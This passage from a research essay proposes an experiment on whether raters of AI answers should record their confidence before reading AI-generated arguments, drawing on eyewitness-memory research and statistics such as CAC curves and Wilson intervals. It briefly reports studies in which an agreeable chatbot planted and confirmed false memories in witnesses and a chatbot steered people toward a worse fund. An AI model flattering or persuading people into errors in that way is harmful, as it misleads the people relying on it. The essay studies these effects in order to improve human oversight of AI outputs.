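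| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.02 | 2.26 |

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as those who went straight to the test, and about twice as much confidence in them. Confidence in true memories was the same in both groups, so the gap in confidence between true and false memories shrank by about a third, from 1.8 points to 1.2. People were still much surer of what they had really seen, but their confidence had become less useful for picking out their mistakes, which is similar to the effect of police praise on eyewitnesses.

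The agreeable chatbot combined misleading questions with praise, so it is hard to tell which caused the false memories. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions but did not respond to the answers. The agreeable chatbot produced more false memories (1.82 against 1.34), so its responses seem to have contributed. Confidence in false memories did not differ significantly between the two groups at first, but a week later it was higher in the agreeable chatbot group (1.12 against 0.79).

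Chan and colleagues measured memory for details of a crime, not identifications from a lineup. They published averages, but a CAC plot requires the number of true and false memories at each level of confidence. Their chatbot was also instructed to agree with everything, so the experiment does not show what a well-designed interviewing system would do. It does show that an AI system can contribute to a witness's mistake and then confirm it.

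Over the week, the witnesses who had answered no misleading questions went from 0.54 false memories to 1.02 and became more confident in them. They may have forgotten parts of the video, and the questions in the first memory test may also have planted some of the false details. The number of false memories hardly changed in the group with the agreeable chatbot.

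## Should a rater's confidence be recorded before the AI argument is shown, and how would one test it?

Eyewitness researchers want police to record confidence at the first identification and courts to rely on that record. Wixted, Wells and colleagues argued in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021) that the first test contaminates every later one. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes a witness who rejected a lineup that included a man named Flores. By his trial she was certain he was the man she had seen, and the jury convicted him and he was sent to death row.

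An AI rater could likewise give a verdict and a confidence rating after reading the answer but before reading an argument about it. In the earlier worked example, raters confidently accepted 63 answers without arguments (60 of them right) and 110 with them (85 right). If the same raters had given both sets of ratings and stayed sure about the first 63, the arguments would have made them sure about another 47 answers, of which only 25 (53 percent) were right. A developer who recorded confidence only after the argument could not separate these 47 answers from the 63 that raters were already sure about.

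If 45 of those 47 answers had been right, confidence recorded after the argument would have been as trustworthy as confidence recorded before it. A developer therefore has good reason to record confidence before showing the argument, but should record it again afterwards, because the value of the second rating depends on how good the arguments are. Asking for confidence early may also change what raters conclude later, so a test has to measure that effect.

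### People who answer before they see the AI

In one version of this technique, called cognitive forcing, people make their own prediction before they see the AI system's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with the method. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such methods reduced uncritical acceptance of AI recommendations more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such methods failed, particularly among participants with little inclination for effortful thinking.

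*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomized trial of 70 American doctors, who each had up to six diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven doctors could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as medical databases, then read the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers.

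The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing it and 82 percent after. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two orders runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first, so it is unclear which order is better overall. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percent better, a statistically significant difference. The AI's own answers scored slightly higher than either group's. People lose little by following an adviser that good, so the trial is weaker evidence about what happens when the adviser is often wrong.

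The order of information can matter even when everyone gives an early judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products three times: after reading the product description, after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and after reading the other. The AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, but the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, as witnesses do with police feedback. The ratings were opinions about products, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries made anyone more accurate.

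People who start out confident are also less likely to change their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with the participant, higher initial confidence went with lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 75 percent of the time at 1 and 25 percent at 5. This resistance helps when confident first answers are usually right, but on hard questions it may keep people from correcting confident mistakes.

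### What an early answer costs

*Beyond AI advice* pools ten sets of human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person's own judgement about 21 times and wrongly disagreed about 13 times. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of the cases where it correctly disagreed, but kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it wrongly disagreed. They were therefore right in 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, and would have been right in 21 if they had always followed the AI. The figures do not show whether answering first made people stubborn or they would have distrusted the AI anyway.

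Relying on raters' first judgements loses more when those judgements are little better than guesses. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants chose an answer and stated the probability that it was correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent. Among first answers that people said were more than guesses, accuracy was still only 60 percent. A developer who relied on the first answers would have lost most of what these raters could contribute. But the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, so much of the improvement may have come from participants deferring to it.

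A rater's first answer can also serve as an independent check on the AI. *Beyond AI advice* proposes the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the advice, but it required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

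Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The accuracy of the procedure is then:

(p × a) + [p × (1 − a) × p] + [(1 − p) × a × p]

If p and a are both 75 percent, the procedure is right 84 percent of the time. If p falls to 55 percent, as in the first answers that Recchia and colleagues collected, it is right only 67 percent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. This weakness also appeared in practice, where the tree did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people without help were right 51.1 percent of the time.

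### Choosing the items and the groups

To test the rule, researchers could take hard questions with known answers and sample an AI system's answers to each question until they had one right and one wrong answer of similar length. Each rater would see only one of the two, and half of all the answers shown would be wrong. The questions would then be equally hard for right and wrong answers, and the wrong answers would be mistakes the system actually makes. The results would not cover questions the system always gets right.

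The same system would then write an argument for each candidate answer and another against it. Researchers should fix these texts in advance. In the doctors' trial, transcripts suggested that the answers doctors pasted in had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, so doctors who answered differently may have received different advice. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a registered trial, avoids this by using pre-written messages instead of a live language model.

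Researchers would assign each rater at random to one of four groups:

| Text after the candidate answer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Neutral text about the topic, with no argument | Shows how much people change after extra time and a second look |
| Argument for the candidate | Shows the effect of one-sided persuasion |
| Argument against the candidate | Shows whether criticism exposes errors or only creates doubt |
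| Both arguments, in random order | Shows whether people can use one argument to test the other |

Raters should stay in the same group throughout, because an AI's effect on confidence can carry over to later questions, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment. All the groups should also work during the same period, because performance might vary with the time of day or week and with practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people who check facts, repeated its baseline test for this reason.

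Half the candidates have to be wrong because a system's good and bad arguments may not have equal effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, but one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. Arguments for and against a candidate may also differ in strength, since negative AI summaries changed people's opinions more than positive ones in the product experiment.

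The group with both arguments has a precedent in Recchia's first experiment, where half the participants read a case for each answer before talking to the AI. These participants moved less towards the AI's answer. Someone who began at 50 percent would have moved to about 74 percent, compared with 83 percent for those who read no arguments. They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Their probability estimates were slightly less well calibrated, probably because doubting the AI is a disadvantage when it is right three times out of four.

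Within each of the four groups, half the raters would answer before and after reading the text, and the other half only after. Comparing the final answers of the two halves would show whether committing early makes people more accurate, more stubborn, or neither. Without the raters who answer only afterward, researchers could not tell whether the final confidence came from the argument alone or partly from defending an earlier verdict.

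### What each rater does

Before the test, raters would practise on a few items and learn the right answers, then receive no more feedback. Researchers should tell them that some candidate answers are wrong, but not how many. For each item, a rater would:

1. Read the question and the candidate answer.
2. Accept or reject the candidate and state, from 0 to 100 percent, how confident they are in that verdict. (Raters who answer only afterwards skip this step.)
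3. Read the argument, both arguments or the neutral text, with a minimum reading time that is the same for everyone.
4. Accept or reject the candidate, and state their confidence in this final verdict.

The confidence question should have the same wording both times and refer to the verdict just given. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes people's confidence before a task from their confidence after it. If researchers asked "How well will you do?" at step 2 and "How sure are you?" at step 4, they would be comparing different things.

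The experiment could also record what raters look up, because a rater who became confident after opening a source has better grounds than one who only saw that a source existed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites work in which people clicked on an AI answer's sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

### Drawing the curves

Researchers would draw a CAC plot for each group from the final answers, and another from the first answers where they exist. They should choose a small number of confidence bands before seeing the data. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* divided confidence into seven bands and split the witnesses by every experimental condition. This left very few answers in some bands, so the error bars were very wide.

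Raters also reject candidates, and the developer may want to act on those rejections. Rejections need a separate plot, showing the share of rejected candidates that are wrong, because witnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy less well when they reject a lineup than when they choose someone from it.

Each group also needs an ROC curve, because a lower CAC plot could mean that an argument has confused raters or only that it has made them less cautious. Rotello and Chen (2016) show in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* that measures of the probability that an identified suspect is guilty have the same ambiguity. Because raters also state their confidence when they reject a candidate, the ROC curve can continue through the rejections, from the least confident to the most. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates the two effects in an experiment on AI assistance.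 It measures discriminability and the threshold for saying yes with each type of help and in a group without AI.

For raters who answered twice, researchers can also count changes of mind. When a person's first answer differs from the AI's, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes switching to a correct answer from keeping a correct answer when the AI is wrong. The most direct test of the lineup rule is to take the final verdicts that raters were sure about and group them by the raters' initial confidence. If raters who were sure from the start are right more often than those who became sure later, the first confidence rating contains information that the final one lacks.

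Half the candidates in the experiment are wrong, so a developer whose system is right more or less often must adjust the plots with Bayes' rule. The adjustment will be wrong if raters behave differently at the two base rates. They may well, since people have more reason to be suspicious when half the items are wrong. Researchers could check this by giving an extra group a realistic share of wrong candidates, but they would need many more ratings to observe enough errors.

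Eyewitness researchers already have software for most of this. *pyWitness 1.0* (Mickes, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues, 2023) describes a free toolkit that draws CAC and ROC curves, compares the areas under ROC curves and simulates data to help plan an experiment's size. Researchers could enter ratings of a single answer in its format for showups by setting the lineup size to one and recording a correct answer as a guilty suspect and an acceptance as an identification. The version in that paper has no setting for the base rate, so they would have to adjust for it themselves.

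### How many ratings are enough?

In the earlier example, 57 of a rater's 60 confident acceptances were correct, which gave an interval of about 86 to 98 percent. This is a Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty that works well for percentages near 0 or 100. If p is the observed share, n the number of ratings and z is 1.96, the 95 percent interval is:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

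For 570 out of 600, the interval narrows to 93.0–96.5 percent. With the smaller sample, a developer could not tell whether one in seven confident acceptances was wrong or only one in fifty.

In the worked example, raters without arguments confidently accepted 63 of every 200 candidates. At that rate, a group of 48 people judging 40 items each would give about 600 confident acceptances. The full experiment has eight groups (four kinds of text, each with and without a first answer), so it would need 384 raters. That is enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent would require about 430 independent confident acceptances in each group.

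But several verdicts by one rater are not independent. Statisticians measure how much they resemble each other by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one rater's verdicts are no more alike than different raters' verdicts and 1 if each rater is always right or always wrong. If each rater contributes m verdicts, n verdicts hold about as much information as this number of independent ones:

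n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose ρ is 0.2. If ten raters contribute 60 confident acceptances each, the 600 verdicts give only as much information as about 47 independent ones, and the interval around 95 percent widens to 85 to 98 percent. If 48 raters contribute 12 or 13 each, the 600 verdicts are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the interval is 91 to 97 percent. For the same number of verdicts, having more raters narrows the interval more than having more items per rater.

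Verdicts on the same question also resemble each other, because a misleading candidate can fool many people. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 106 people each judged 48 questions, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between participants (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). An experiment with hundreds of raters and ten questions could produce very precise estimates for those ten questions but poor ones for any others.

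Bootstrapping can account for both kinds of clustering. A computer draws raters at random from the sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws questions in the same way, keeps the drawn raters' verdicts on the drawn questions, and recalculates the curve. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results at each confidence level form the interval. The pyWitness paper also uses 2,000 repetitions, but its example data come from witnesses, who usually take one test each, so researchers would need to adapt the resampling for raters who judge many items.

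A pooled curve may not describe any individual. Suppose half the raters always say they are sure and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half always say they are unsure and are right 60 percent of the time. The pooled curve rises steeply only because the confident raters are the more accurate ones, and no rater's confidence helps to separate that person's right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer who replaced the weaker half with confident people might find that the relationship had disappeared. Researchers should therefore also compare each rater's accuracy when sure with that rater's accuracy when unsure, and then average these differences.

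### How to act on each result

The table gives invented results for 100 right and 100 wrong candidates. Each cell shows how many of each the raters accepted, with the accuracy in brackets.

| Result | Accepted when sure | Accepted when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 60 right, 3 wrong (95%) | 20 right, 10 wrong (67%) |
| Same curve, more sure answers | 80 right, 4 wrong (95%) | 10 right, 5 wrong (67%) |
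| Lower top end | 85 right, 25 wrong (77%) | 6 right, 3 wrong (67%) |
| Flat curve | 70 right, 30 wrong (70%) | 14 right, 6 wrong (70%) |
| Higher accuracy throughout | 75 right, 1 wrong (99%) | 18 right, 4 wrong (82%) |

In the second row, the CAC plot is the same, but raters are sure about 84 accepted candidates instead of 63. If they had merely become less cautious, accuracy would have fallen. In the signal detection model, d′ has risen from about 2.1 to 2.6, so the arguments have helped raters tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. The developer can rely on final confidence and send fewer items to a specialist.

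A lower top end means "sure" has become a weaker sign of a correct answer. This could happen if arguments mostly lead raters to accept more wrong candidates, as in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where explanations increased agreement mainly with wrong predictions. The developer should then treat raters who were sure from the start differently from those who became sure after reading the argument.

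That distinction can matter even when the system is usually right. If 750 of 1,000 candidates are right, the rates in the worked example give about 458 acceptances by raters who were sure both before and after the argument, and 98 percent of these are correct. About 242 more come from raters who became sure only after the argument, and about 55 of those are wrong. Together the confident acceptances are 91 percent correct, which might look good enough to leave unchecked. Sending only the second group to a specialist would catch most of the errors.

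How accurate ratings must be to skip review depends on the costs of errors and checks. If an unnoticed error costs ten times as much as a specialist's check, and the specialist is always right, any group of ratings that is less than 90 percent accurate is worth reviewing. Developers can combine this threshold with other signals, such as the AI's own confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people rated only the 611 items on which the AI's confidence was 75 percent or lower, because the AI was more accurate when it was more confident.

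When several raters judge the same answer, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each confident acceptance. A suitable weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the rate at which raters confidently accept right answers and the rate at which they confidently accept wrong ones. For ratings made before the argument is shown, this is ln(60 ÷ 3), or 3.0. If the argument makes confident ratings less accurate, the weight for later ratings is ln(85 ÷ 25), or 1.2, so one early rating counts for more than two later ones. Even 1.2 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, and people who have read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake.

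If the curve for final confidence is flat, final confidence should not affect how much weight a rating gets or whether it is reviewed. If the curve is flat at 70 percent accuracy, most developers would want a specialist to check everything, or a random sample if they only need to know how often the system is wrong. They might still use the confidence recorded before the AI argument if its own curve is steep. If the curve is flat at 98 percent, even low-confidence ratings would be safe to accept.

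Higher accuracy at every confidence level is the strongest reason to rely on the later answer. Raters cannot achieve it here by simply deferring to an argument for the candidate, because half the candidates are wrong, so a rater who always deferred would be right half the time. If the improvement appears only when raters read both arguments, the developer should show both.

Raters who commit to an answer before seeing the argument may end up less accurate than those who answer only afterwards. If so, the developer could ask one person to judge the candidate alone and another to judge it with the argument. The argument would not influence the first judgement, and the second person would have no earlier answer to stick to, but this requires an extra rating. Kokje and colleagues (2026), who studied AI advice for matching faces, conclude that no single way of presenting advice suits every use.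 The best arrangement for raters may also differ between tasks, so a developer would need to run the comparison on the kind of output its raters judge.
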